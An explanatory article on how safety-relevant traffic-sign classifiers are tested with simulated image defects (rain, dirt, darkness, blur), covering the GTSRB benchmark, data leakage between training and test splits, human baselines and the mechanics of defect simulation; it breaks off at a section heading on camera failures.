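# Testing safety-relevant image classifiers on benchmark data with simulated defects

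## What is being tested, and why real photographs are altered to test it

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and assigns it one label from a fixed list. For example, a traffic sign classifier takes a small picture of a sign and returns "stop", "speed limit 50" or another label from its list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable values called parameters. Developers supply photographs with known labels, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the network's answers match those labels as often as possible, without anyone writing rules for what a stop sign looks like.

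Before a carmaker relies on such a classifier, someone has to find out how well it copes with rain, darkness, dirt or blur. Anything that degrades a picture in this way is called an image defect, though researchers also write "corruption", "quality deficit" or "camera failure". A common test is to take public photographs of traffic signs, add defects by computer, and count the wrong answers. Counting is necessary because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) points out, when a network takes a cat for a dog, no programmer can find the faulty line of code and repair it, and some mistakes will always remain. The proportion of wrong answers is therefore better evidence about a classifier than a single wrong answer, provided the pictures are a fair sample of some larger set.

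### From the roadside to the dashboard

A sign passes through several programs before it affects a car. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe one such chain. A detector searches video frames for regions that look like signs and draws a box round each, without deciding which sign it is. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a run of boxes counts as one physical sign. The software discards boxes that are too small to read, widens the others slightly, cuts them out and scales them to a fixed size. Only then does the classifier start work. For every class on its list it computes a score between 0 and 1, using a function called softmax that makes the scores add up to 1. The class with the highest score becomes the answer:

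ŷ = argmax_c P(c | x)

Here x is the cropped picture, c runs over the classes, and P(c | x) is the score. In a last step, the system smooths its answers over time. It keeps the five latest answers for each sign, assigns a label once enough of them agree with enough confidence, and drops that label only if there is strong evidence against it.

Cars differ in how they use the reading of a road sign. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), an intelligent speed assistance system obtains the speed limit from road signs, map data or infrastructure signals. It shows the limit to the driver and either warns a driver who exceeds it or tries to hold the speed down. New cars of existing models have had to carry such a system in the EU since July 2024, according to the trade publication Driving Vision News. In an automated vehicle, the reading feeds software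 that plans the vehicle's path. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such a vehicle, in which a separate checking channel can reject a plan and switch to a fallback.

A classifier is safety-relevant if its mistakes can contribute to harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines a safety component more generally as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Software that serves only convenience falls outside this definition. Whether misreading a road sign affects safety depends on how the vehicle uses the result. A wrong speed limit on a display may only distract the driver for a moment, while a missed stop sign can send an automated vehicle into crossing traffic. The tracker, the map or the checking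 channel may also catch the mistake, so testing the classifier alone does not give the error rate of the whole car.

A classifier can misread a sign in heavy rain without malfunctioning. Salako and Muhammad explain that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as built but are still insufficient. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI. Misreading a sign in rain is an insufficiency, and finding such problems requires testing under the conditions that provoke them.

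### What a test score means

Developers divide their labelled photographs into training, validation and testing data, for which *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act gives the usual definitions. They use training data to fit the parameters, validation data to tune whatever the training algorithm does not set by itself, and testing data to evaluate the system independently before it goes into service. They keep the sets separate because a network can do very well on photographs it has learned from and poorly on new ones. Developers who try fifty versions and keep the one that does best on a given set have, in effect, fitted their classifier to that set as well.

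Some projects also set aside part of the data as a calibration set. Developers compare the classifier's softmax scores on this set with its actual mistakes to work out the probability of error at a given score. They do this because training doesn't guarantee that a prediction with a score of 0.9 has a 90 percent chance of being right.

Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, and the error rate is the remainder. A classifier that gets 9,900 of 10,000 images right has an accuracy of 99 percent and an error rate of 1 percent. That error rate applies on the road only if the test images resemble those the car's camera will record and include each kind of image in similar proportions.

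Wiesbrock illustrates the point about proportions with pets. Suppose a classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 percent accuracy. Another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy for German pets is 90.7 percent, and both testers' results are wrong for that population even though they counted correctly.

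For traffic signs, put conditions in place of pets. If p(s) is the share of images that the camera takes in condition s, and e(s) is the classifier's error rate in that condition, then

error rate in use = Σ p(s) · e(s)

with the sum running over all the conditions for which the classifier is meant. Those are its intended conditions of use, which engineers also call the operational design domain. Every test set fills in the p(s) whether or not anybody chose them. If a collection contains almost no heavy rain, heavy rain has almost no weight in the score, however wet the country is.

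### Why testers alter photographs

Public image collections have gaps. Jöckel and Kläs (2019), in *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation*, judged that many test datasets contain too few representative defects. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, add that traffic sign datasets typically come from restricted regions and don't cover every category of sign.

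Collecting the missing photographs on the road would take a lot of driving, because rare conditions seldom coincide. Suppose that one sign in 100 appears in heavy rain, one in 50 is seen through a dirty lens, and one in 50 is a stop sign. If these are independent, only one sign in 250,000 is a stop sign seen in heavy rain through a dirty lens, and a car would have to pass about 25 million signs to photograph a hundred of them. These figures are invented, but realistic ones multiply in the same way. People then have to label the pictures by hand, and Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, give that work as the reason why test sets have to be small. Human labellers are presumably also least sure about the worst pictures.

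Altering existing photographs avoids both problems. In this method, called augmentation, the tester starts from a base image, a real benchmark photograph with nothing added, and uses software to draw the defect into it. In *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software* (2019), Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández presented software for seven defects: rain, darkness, backlight, motion blur, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens and steam on the lens. They used GTSRB, a public benchmark of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Its images are already cropped to the sign, so a test on them skips the detection step and doesn't count signs that a detector would miss in the rain.

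An altered image needs no new label, since a stop sign behind simulated rain is still a stop sign. The tester also sets the severity (strength) of the defect and can test the same sign with darkness alone, dirt alone, and both together. Unaltered road photographs rarely allow that comparison, because a sign on a wet night differs from a sign on a dry morning in many ways besides the rain.

But the tester can no longer be sure that the defect affects the classifier as the real thing would. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts from synthetic ones. A shift is a difference between the ordinary images and the test images. It is natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if somebody modified existing images to test robustness. Photographs from a rainy night are a natural shift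 away from photographs of a dry day, and dry-day photographs with streaks drawn into them are a synthetic one. Taori and colleagues find synthetic shifts appealing because they are precisely defined and easy to apply to any image. Natural shifts have neither advantage. A wet night changes the light, the reflections and the spray on the lens all at once, and nobody has a full list of the changes. The extent to which a result on simulated defects also holds for naturally degraded images is called transfer, and it has to be measured.

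### Altering images to teach, and altering them to test

The same software can also produce training data, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In training, augmentation adds altered copies of photographs to a limited set of examples. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, trained two sign classifiers on GTSRB photographs that they cropped at random, rotated by up to 15 degrees, shifted slightly in colour and occasionally converted to greyscale. Training pictures don't have to look like anything a camera would record, as long as they improve the classifier.

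In testing, the altered images make the task harder, and the classifier does not learn from them. Berghoff and colleagues also tested this way, using noise, blur, changes in brightness and stickers on the signs. The labels must still be correct, so they mirrored only signs that stay in the same class when mirrored, unlike "turn left", which becomes "turn right".

A test score means something different if the classifier was trained on the same defects it is tested on. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, published a set of altered test photographs of everyday objects and asked researchers not to train on its defects, so that the test would measure how networks handle defects that are new to them. They allow ordinary cropping and mirroring in training, and they ask anyone who does train on the test defects to state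 it clearly. Other researchers deliberately train on simulated defects. Atif et al., in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, compared "regular" classifiers, trained on original images with the usual scaling and shifting, with "augmented" ones, whose training images also included simulated camera failures. Both designs are legitimate, but the first measures how a classifier handles an unfamiliar defect, while the second measures how much it gains from training on a defect before being tested on it.

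### One stop sign, from photograph to score

A car with a camera drives towards a stop sign on a dry afternoon. Benchmark developers crop the sign from one frame, label it "stop" and place it in the test set, so that the classifier never learns from it. A tester then chooses to simulate heavy rain on a November evening and a lens that the driver has not cleaned for weeks. The software darkens the picture, draws streaks across it and adds a patchy brown film, but keeps the label "stop".

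The tester now runs the classifier on both versions. Suppose it returns 0.98 for "stop" on the base image, but 0.41 for "stop" and 0.47 for "no entry", another red sign with white on it, on the altered image. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer, so its answer for the altered image is "no entry". This counts as a full error in the accuracy calculation, even though the two scores are close. Because the classifier read the base image correctly, the tester can attribute the error to the added defects.

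The tester repeats this over thousands of base images and many situations, and divides the number of errors by the number of images. The result depends on judging that the simulated darkness, rain and dirt look enough like the real thing, and that the sign can still be read. At some severity the sign disappears altogether, and it is no longer fair to expect a person or a machine to answer "stop".

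### Three questions that people put to the score

Somebody choosing between two classifiers needs only a ranking. Both classifiers get the same altered images, so a flaw in the simulated rain matters little if it lowers both classifiers' accuracy equally, but it distorts the comparison if it affects one more than the other. The mix of conditions can also change the ranking, unless one classifier is more accurate in every condition. If classifier A misreads 1 percent of clear images and 20 percent of rainy ones, and classifier B misreads 2 percent and 10 percent, A makes fewer mistakes when less than one image in eleven is rainy, and B makes fewer when the share is higher.

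Developers repairing a classifier want to know which conditions break it. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) uses the software engineering term "debug testing" for the search for as many faults as possible, regardless of how often each would occur in operation. Such a search can therefore include rare combinations of defects at high severity. The simulated defects still have to be realistic enough that the failures would recur on the road, or developers will spend their time repairing weaknesses that appear only in simulation. A test that finds no failures proves less than one that does. Berghoff and colleagues say their method can identify failure modes but cannot provide absolute guarantees.

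How often the classifier will fail in use is by far the hardest of these questions to answer. Tests that estimate this rate are called operational testing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, express the answer as a probability of misclassification per input. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how reliably the classifier handles each cell, and weight the cells by how often the application will produce them. This is again the sum of p(s) · e(s), but both factors now have to be right in absolute terms. The base images have to be typical of the signs the car will meet. Simulated rain has to cause errors at the same rate as real rain, whereas a ranking needed only the right order. The frequencies of defects, including those that occur together, have to match the roads. If most errors happen in heavy rain, a tester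 who overstates the frequency of heavy rain tenfold will overstate the failure rate nearly tenfold.

The claim also needs to specify whether its failure rate is per image, per sign or per kilometre, because a camera takes many pictures of each sign it passes. Salako and Muhammad assign separate probabilities to false alarms and missed alarms. A sign classifier needs a similar distinction, because missing a stop sign and stopping for one that does not exist endanger different people.

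A test set that suits one of these purposes can be poor for another. Guerriero and colleagues explain that a set full of difficult cases exposes many failures but does not represent operation, while a representative set for a good classifier consists mostly of images it reads correctly, so developers learn little from it. The European rules on speed assistance include requirements of both kinds. Systems must recognise numerical speed limit signs that show no significant damage, such as fading or bending, and a finite list of test cases can check this. Systems must also be designed to "avoid or minimise the error rate under real driving conditions", which concerns how often errors occur. To estimate that frequency from altered photographs, a tester also needs weather records, traffic data and a defensible guess about how dirty cameras get in use.

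## The base photographs and how they are divided

Jöckel and colleagues added simulated rain and dirt to photographs from GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. A group at Ruhr-Universität Bochum built the benchmark with a colleague in Copenhagen and ran a competition on it in 2011. Until then, research groups had mostly tested sign classifiers on private collections, so nobody could compare their results. Any test that starts from GTSRB photographs depends on this group's choices about what to record, what to keep and how to divide the data.

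### From ten hours of video to 51,840 pictures

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012) collected about 10 hours of video while driving on different types of road in Germany, always by day, in March, October and November 2010. Their camera had automatic exposure and took 25 frames a second, each 1360 by 1024 pixels. As the car approached a physical sign, the camera recorded it in a series of frames, which they call a track. After labelling, they had 144,769 images of 2,416 signs in 70 classes.

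They kept about a third of these images. They threw out every track with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine tracks, and took 30 evenly spaced images from each longer track. That left 51,840 images in 43 classes, or 1,728 signs at 30 images each.

The limit of 30 images per track corrects for the speed of the car. A track could have from 5 to 250 images, and a slow car collects many that are almost identical. Stop signs, yield signs and low speed limits stand where cars are slow, so they would have been overrepresented without a limit. Stallkamp and colleagues still wanted more than one image per sign, because a sign's appearance changes a good deal as the car approaches. The sign is small and coarse from far away and tends to blur close up, and the light and viewing angle may change. The signs in the finished collection measure from 15 by 15 to 222 by 193 pixels, plus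 a margin of about 10 percent.

These rules also removed some difficult cases. At 25 frames a second, 30 images take 1.2 seconds, so the collection leaves out signs that the camera recorded only briefly, for example because the car was moving fast or a lorry blocked the view. It also leaves out 27 classes that were too rare on the routes driven.

### Why all pictures of a sign must stay together

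Stallkamp and colleagues divided the collection at random into a basic training set with half of the images, a validation set with a quarter and a test set with a quarter. They kept each class's share the same in every part and put all images of each physical sign in a single part. Developers may combine the first two parts into a full training set, which has 39,209 images of 1,307 signs (one sign's track is missing an image).

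The second condition matters because images from one track show the same scratches, the same sticker, the same tree in the background and similar light. A network that has memorised one of them will probably classify neighbouring images correctly too, even if it has learned little about stop signs in general. If images from one track appear in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures memorisation, a problem engineers call leakage.

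Suppose a tester ignores the tracks and assigns each image at random, with an 80 percent chance of training and a 20 percent chance of testing. A track stays in one part only if all 30 of its images happen to go the same way, so the probability that it ends up in both is

1 − 0.8³⁰ − 0.2³⁰ ≈ 0.999

Of the 1,728 tracks, about two would have all their images in the same set, almost certainly the training set. On average, 23 of the 29 other images in a test image's track would be in the training set. The chance that none would be there is 0.2²⁹, which is effectively zero, so the test set would contain no signs that are new to the classifier.

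Stallkamp and colleagues could not tell whether two earlier studies had avoided using images of the same signs for both training and testing. Keller and colleagues reported in 2008 that their classifier correctly classified 92.4 percent of 1,233 images of speed limit signs, but it is unclear whether the training images showed some of the same signs. Maldonado Bascón and colleagues reported 95.5 percent in 2010 on a collection of about 36,000 Spanish images in 193 classes, which they had divided at random, preserving only the class proportions.

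Some studies pool GTSRB's images and divide them again instead of keeping the dataset's own division. *A Geometric Method for Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Real-time* (2022) randomly split GTSRB into 60 percent for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing, and used the test part as inputs that were not present in the other two. If it drew individual images, each test image was new, but virtually every one showed a physical sign that also appeared in the training images.

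Engineers define leakage differently. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at a car manufacturer. Those who verify finished systems described leakage as the same data appearing in both training and validation, while a data scientist also counted very similar data. A random division of GTSRB images has no leakage under the narrower definition, since no file appears twice. The engineers also tended to discover leakage through suspicious results rather than dedicated tools, which is worrying because the usual symptom is a good score.

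There seems to be no published measurement of how much a random division inflates scores on GTSRB itself, but other collections give some idea of the problem's extent. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) reports that between 19.1 and 67.6 percent of the test images in the licence plate benchmarks it covers have near-duplicates in the training set, depending on the benchmark and the division. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) includes a case from GWHD, a benchmark for finding wheat heads in photographs of fields. With a random division, a detector scored 80.0 out of 100 in validation but only 61.5 on the separate test set. When the researchers kept related images on the same side of the division, the validation score fell to 70.0 and the test score rose slightly, to 62.5. The detector was about as good as before, so most of the drop in validation came from removing the inflation in the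 earlier score.

Even a small leak can inflate scores. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), the researchers deliberately leaked images into a clean division in steps, and both of their scores rose by more than 12 percent at each of the first two steps. When they did the same to a division that already leaked, the scores never rose by more than 5 percent. They propose using this difference as a test. If deliberately leaking images into a division hardly changes the score, the division may already contain leaks.

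According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), recent work found that leakage does not necessarily lead developers to choose the wrong model, although it can make the measured performance unreliable. A leaky test may therefore still be adequate for ranking classifiers, but not for estimating how often one will fail in use.

GTSRB's division by sign is stricter than most, but it still leaves some connections between the parts. Two different signs on the same post can go to different parts, with the same sky behind them and the same exposure. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, is divided more strictly, with each city assigned to only one part. GTSRB as published can't be divided that way without knowing where each sign stood.

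### The competition, and people as a yardstick

The competition had two stages. In the online stage, in January 2011, more than 20 teams received unlabelled test images and had three days to submit their answers. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) reports that the organisers set no limit on submissions at first, and that a few teams filled the leaderboard with versions that apparently differed only in their settings. These teams were fitting their classifiers to the test set, so the organisers limited each team to ten submissions. The best score in this stage was 98.98 percent.

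The organisers used previously unseen test images for the final in August. According to *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, the news page of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, each team could submit once and had about 80 minutes to run its classifier. The Swiss team IDSIA won with 99.46 percent accuracy. Its entry averaged the outputs of a committee of convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over a picture.

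The organisers also measured how well people classified the same images. In one experiment, 32 people each classified a random batch of 400, with each test image going to exactly one person. They saw each image at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast, and clicked on one of 43 buttons. Together they got 98.84 percent right. Some of them may have been given harder images than others, so the organisers ran a second experiment. Eight people classified the same 500 validation images, and the best of the eight then classified all 12,630 test images over several sessions and got 99.22 percent right.

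The winning networks beat the best human reader by about a quarter of a percentage point, on isolated crops that look unfamiliar to anyone used to seeing signs from a car. Stallkamp and colleagues judged the difference statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test compares results image by image, although the images come in sets of 30 that show the same sign. People and networks also made different errors. More than 70 percent of the best reader's errors were on speed limit signs, mostly in images too coarse to tell the digits apart. More than 15 percent of the winning networks' errors came from a single diamond-shaped priority sign. Half of the images of that sign were so overexposed that its yellow centre had almost vanished. People rarely have trouble with it, because no other sign has its shape.

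The 2011 paper gives the human result for the online stage as 99.81 percent, which must be a misprint. The same paper gives 97.39 percent for speed limits, which make up about a third of the images, so a perfect score on everything else would bring the total to only 99.1 percent.

### Near-perfect scores on 421 signs

Scores have since moved closer to 100 percent. The top network on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *gtsrb results* page, which stopped taking submissions in July 2020, scored 99.71 percent. *Bridging the Gap between Real and Synthetic Traffic Sign Repositories* (Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes, 2022) cites 99.81 percent for a network that Haloi described in 2015 and reports 99.85 percent for the best of its own three-network ensembles. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of misread images.

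| Who or what read the test images | Accuracy | Misread, of 12,630 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, team CAOR (2011) | 96.14% | 488 |
| 32 people, one batch each | 98.84% | 147 |
| Best single person | 99.22% | 99 |
| Committee of networks, team IDSIA (2011) | 99.46% | 68 |
| Top of the official leaderboard | 99.71% | 37 |
| Haloi's network (2015) | 99.81% | 24 |
| Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes, best ensemble | 99.85% | 19 |

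*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.9 percent accuracy on GTSRB for a standard modern network and describes the benchmark as saturated, with almost no room left for improvement. Even a simple network can come close to that level. Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes averaged 99.64 percent with a deliberately plain one of 2.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

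These last tenths of a percent depend on very few signs. At 30 images per sign, the 12,630 test images show about 421 different signs, and each sign accounts for 0.24 percentage points. The top of the leaderboard and the best ensemble differ by 18 images, fewer than the 30 that one sign contributes. A rare class may have only two or three signs in the test set, since a quarter of nine tracks is just over two. Altering the images makes the test harder and spreads the classifiers' scores out again, but it adds no signs, so the error bars have to be based on about 421 signs however many altered copies a tester makes.

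At this level, mistakes in the labels would also start to matter. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that reviewers checked samples of 200 labels from each of two other benchmarks and found six that were certainly wrong in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and three in Cityscapes. Such errors can change which classifier looks better. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports that on the large photo collection ImageNet, with corrected labels, a smaller network overtakes a larger one if originally mislabelled images become just 6 percent more common.

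Searches found no comparable audit of GTSRB for wrong labels or for signs that occur twice, though one may exist. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's *gtsrb dataset* page says that the labels are reliable and that each real sign occurs only once. It records one correction, to image sizes that were off by a pixel. Stallkamp and colleagues mention two test images that the winning committee misclassified because inaccurate annotations had left the signs off-centre.

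The high scores are some evidence that the labels are good. If a whole track in the test set had the wrong label, a classifier that read every sign correctly would have 30 images marked wrong and score 99.76 percent. Several classifiers have scored higher than that, so a mislabelled track is unlikely, unless the training set contains the same mistake and the classifiers have learned it. A few single images could still be mislabelled, and they would account for a good part of the 19 remaining errors.

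### What the photographs leave out

GTSRB contains only daytime driving, so testers who need night images have to simulate them. The published descriptions don't mention snow, and there can't be much of it because none of the recordings are from December to February. There are no summer recordings either, so the dataset lacks that season's high sun and the leaves that grow in front of signs.

The pictures also come from one camera in one country. Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes tested networks trained on GTSRB on Belgian and Croatian signs with the same meanings. Accuracy fell from 99.64 to 97.18 percent, or from about one error in 280 images to one in 35. Networks trained on Belgian signs reached only 82.39 percent on German and Croatian ones. These results show that a near-perfect score on one collection guarantees little when several conditions change at once. They don't show how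 much of the loss is due to the camera, because light and sign designs also differ between the collections.

Even in Germany, signs have changed since GTSRB was made. Sielemann and colleagues generated artificial images for 211 German sign classes, including some that the authorities published only in 2020. GTSRB covers 43 of these classes. Signs within a class also vary, because manufacturers use slightly different lettering and older versions stay on the road. Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes found variants in GTSRB's test set that were missing from its training set or that they could not make out there. Accuracy improved when they added these variants to their artificial training images.

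GTSRB consists only of cropped traffic signs, so it contains no billboards or shop signs that a classifier should reject. The crops also follow carefully drawn boxes, whereas a detector in a car may cut off the edge of a sign. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum published full street scenes separately, in *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, but that collection has only 900 images, each with up to six signs.

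GTSRB also doesn't record the weather in each picture, which affects any simulation built on it. A base image may already be blurred, dark, overexposed or covered in stickers, and the data doesn't indicate this. If a tester adds medium-severity darkness to a picture that was already dim, the result is darker than the label "medium" suggests.

### Divide first, then alter

Simulated defects create another opportunity for leakage. Suppose a tester makes 28 altered versions of every photograph and divides them all at random between training and testing. The same photograph will then appear in training with dirt on it and in testing with rain on it. Because the classifier was trained on the picture underneath the rain, the tester will overestimate how well it handles rain.

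The remedy is to divide the signs before altering the images, so that every altered copy stays in the same part as its sign. This applies to the calibration set too. If it shares signs with the training set, the classifier makes too few mistakes on it, and the error probabilities derived from it are too low.

Some collections already include altered copies. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of discarded computer hardware, put each altered copy in the same group as its source image and then assigned whole groups to training or testing. By its measure, a random division would have given 75 percent of the test images a near-duplicate in training, and dividing by group reduced this to zero. It found near-duplicates by reducing each picture to a 64-bit fingerprint and grouping pictures whose fingerprints differed from that of a central image in at most six bits. Fingerprints are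 a useful check where nobody recorded which pictures belong together. But the same sign can have quite different fingerprints at 60 metres and at 10 metres, so track numbers are safer where they exist.

GTSRB supplies track numbers, which identify pictures of the same sign, only for its training set. The organisers shuffled the test images and removed the numbers so that nobody could infer a sign's class from other pictures of it. A tester can still alter these images one at a time, but cannot apply the same simulated rain to all 30 pictures of a sign. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, therefore set the official test set aside and divided the 1,307 training tracks by sign into new training, calibration and test sets. They then altered the images in each set. Their classifier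 had fewer signs to learn from, and its scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

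## How a simulated defect is put into a photograph

After dividing the signs, the tester can alter the images. With the software that Jöckel and colleagues wrote for GTSRB, this takes five steps. The developer studies how a defect looks in reality, decides which parameters control its appearance, draws it as two separate layers, merges the layers with the photograph, and combines the result with other defects.

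### Dirt on a stop sign

Real dirt is patchy and partly transparent, so an even brown film would look artificial. For irregular defects, Jöckel and colleagues use simplex noise, which gives neighbouring points similar random values and so forms soft-edged patches. They generate a new pattern for every image, because a network trained on a few fixed patterns could learn to recognise the patterns themselves.

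The dirt's appearance depends on its severity, the situation and any other defects, such as darkness. More severe dirt is more opaque or covers more of the surface, and dirt in a forest has a different colour from dirt in a city.

The software then draws an opacity layer and a colour layer, both the same size as the photograph. The opacity layer holds a number a between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 leaves the photograph as it was and 1 hides it completely. The colour layer holds the colour of the dirt. Blending the two with the photograph gives the new pixel:

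new = (1 − a) · old + a · colour

The software applies this formula separately to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which run from 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel in the red field of a stop sign has the values 180, 40 and 45, the dirt is a brown with the values 110, 90 and 60, and the opacity at that point is 0.4. Then

- red: 0.6 · 180 + 0.4 · 110 = 152
- green: 0.6 · 40 + 0.4 · 90 = 60
- blue: 0.6 · 45 + 0.4 · 60 = 51

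The pixel is still red, but duller. At an opacity of 0.9 it would be 117, 85 and 59, which is almost pure dirt.

The formula also shows why dirt makes a sign harder to read. Suppose a white letter next to this pixel has a green value of 230. Under the same dirt, that value drops to 174, so the difference between letter and background shrinks from 190 to 114, or 60 percent of what it was. An even layer of dirt of any colour multiplies every difference between neighbouring pixels by 1 − a. Uneven dirt also adds edges, which a classifier may mistake for part of the sign.

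Simulated dirt on a sign has to stop at the sign's edge, but GTSRB supplies only rectangular crops with some background in the corners. Jöckel and colleagues find the outline with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its background. It starts from areas that certainly belong to one or the other, learns the typical colours of both, and uses them to assign the remaining pixels. The type of sign determines the starting areas, so the software looks for an octagon in a picture labelled "stop". The result is a sign mask, which marks the pixels assigned to the sign. Jöckel and Kläs call the results promising but do not consider the problem solved. Where the mask is too large, dirt also appears on the background beside the sign.

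### Rain, wind and the direction of travel

Rain appears as streaks that differ slightly in length and direction. The software of Jöckel and colleagues sets the number, length and thickness of the streaks according to the hourly rainfall, and their slant according to the wind and the vehicle's heading. A drop that falls at 7 metres per second in a crosswind of the same speed leaves a streak at 45 degrees, but a headwind of that speed doesn't tilt the streak to either side.

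Their examples range from 11.1 millimetres of rain per hour in still air to 33.3 millimetres in a wind of 26.1 metres per second, which is a severe storm. A tester can take values in these units straight from weather records. However, Jöckel and Kläs say they still had to calibrate the settings against real data, for example to find which setting best represents 4 millimetres of rain. Without this calibration, an image labelled "33.3 mm/h" may show more or less rain than a camera would record in such a downpour.

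Raindrops close to the camera leave longer streaks than those far away, but a photograph doesn't record how far away anything is. Jöckel and colleagues estimate the sign's distance from the size of the box around it, since a small box usually means a distant sign. This gives an approximate distance for the sign but none for the background.

### Why order matters at night

Traffic signs have a reflective coating that makes them shine in a car's headlights, so darkening the whole picture evenly would make signs too hard to read at night. Jöckel and colleagues therefore keep a second mask, the reflection mask, which records where the sign still reflects. It starts as a copy of the sign mask. Where the software has already added dirt to the sign, it weakens the reflection mask so that only the clean parts shine.

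The software must add simulated defects in the right order, for example dirt before darkness. Jöckel and Kläs first apply defects of the object (a dirty sign), then those of the surroundings (darkness), then those of the camera (a steamed lens). These defects affect light in the same order on its way to the sensor.

Software that adds steam on the lens to a night picture has to darken the steam as well as the background. Suppose a background pixel has a brightness of 100 by day and a fifth of that, 20, at night. The steam is light grey by day, with a brightness of 200 and an opacity of 0.5. If the software draws this daytime steam over the night picture, the pixel gets 0.5 · 20 + 0.5 · 200 = 110, which is brighter than it was by day. If the software also reduces the steam to a fifth of its brightness, 40, the pixel gets 0.5 · 20 + 0.5 · 40 = 30.

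Drawing the steam first and darkening the picture afterwards gives the same 30 for the background but the wrong result at the sign. The darkness step leaves the reflective sign bright, so it would also leave the steam in front of it bright, creating a glowing octagonal patch of fog. To prevent such errors, each program in the chain passes the altered picture and the reflection mask to the next. Every program also receives the sign mask, the original image and a list of the other defects.

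Even when the steps are applied in the right order, a darkened day photograph differs from a night photograph because it still contains the shadows cast by the sun. Darkening also turns the washed-out centre of an overexposed priority sign grey, whereas a camera at night might well record yellow. Cameras also produce more visible noise in poor light. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, imitate this effect by lowering the brightness and then adding the kind of random variation that light and electronics cause.

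### Motion blur adds nothing to the picture

Motion blur only rearranges what is already in the photograph, whereas dirt, rain and steam add new content. To simulate it, Jöckel and colleagues blend the original image with a shrunken copy of itself instead of the colour layer. The result looks like a zoom, as if the car had moved towards the sign while the shutter was open.

As a car drives forward, the scene in its camera's picture spreads outwards from the point the car is heading for. For a roadside sign, that point lies outside the crop. A sign 60 centimetres wide and 4 metres to the side of the camera's path shifts nearly seven times as far across the picture as it widens. A zoom centred on the crop reproduces the widening but not the larger shift. To reproduce both, the software would need the sign's position in the full frame.

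A bent or broken sign fits neither pattern, because the software would have to delete part of the sign and invent the background behind it. Jöckel and colleagues left these defects for later, along with branches that hide part of the sign.

### Filters that work on any photograph

Most machine learning researchers use simpler filters that use no information about signs or roads. The best-known set, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 types of defect at five severities each, giving 75 versions of every photograph. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. Fog comes from an algorithm that generates random cloud patterns. The code for frost adds pieces cut from photographs of real frost, according to *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019).

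Such filters are fast and let different teams run the same test, but their severity levels have no physical unit. Level 3 fog is an entry in a list of settings and doesn't correspond to any particular visibility in metres. The original code had separate functions for different image collections because it assumed fixed image sizes. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

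The filters also treat a photograph as a flat surface. Kar and colleagues list the consequences: the same motion blur at every distance, fog that does not thicken further away, and changes of light that ignore the shape of the scene. For fog they use the standard optical model instead. In the notation of the blending formula, the opacity of the fog in front of an object at distance d is

a = 1 − exp(−β · d)

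where β describes how thick the fog is, and the colour is that of the light scattered by the air. With β at 0.02 per metre, which limits visibility to about 150 metres, the fog has an opacity of 0.33 in front of a sign 20 metres away and 0.86 in front of trees at 100 metres. A flat filter gives both the same value. The sign itself is a board at a single distance, so one value suffices for it, but that value has to change as the car approaches, from 0.70 at 60 metres to 0.18 at 10 metres. A tester who applies one level of fog to a whole track misses this.

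When a photograph has no distance data, Kar and colleagues estimate the distances with a neural network and report that the results are physically plausible. They demonstrate this on ordinary photographs of whole scenes, which contain far more information about distance than a tightly cropped photograph of a sign.

### Defects derived from the way cameras fail

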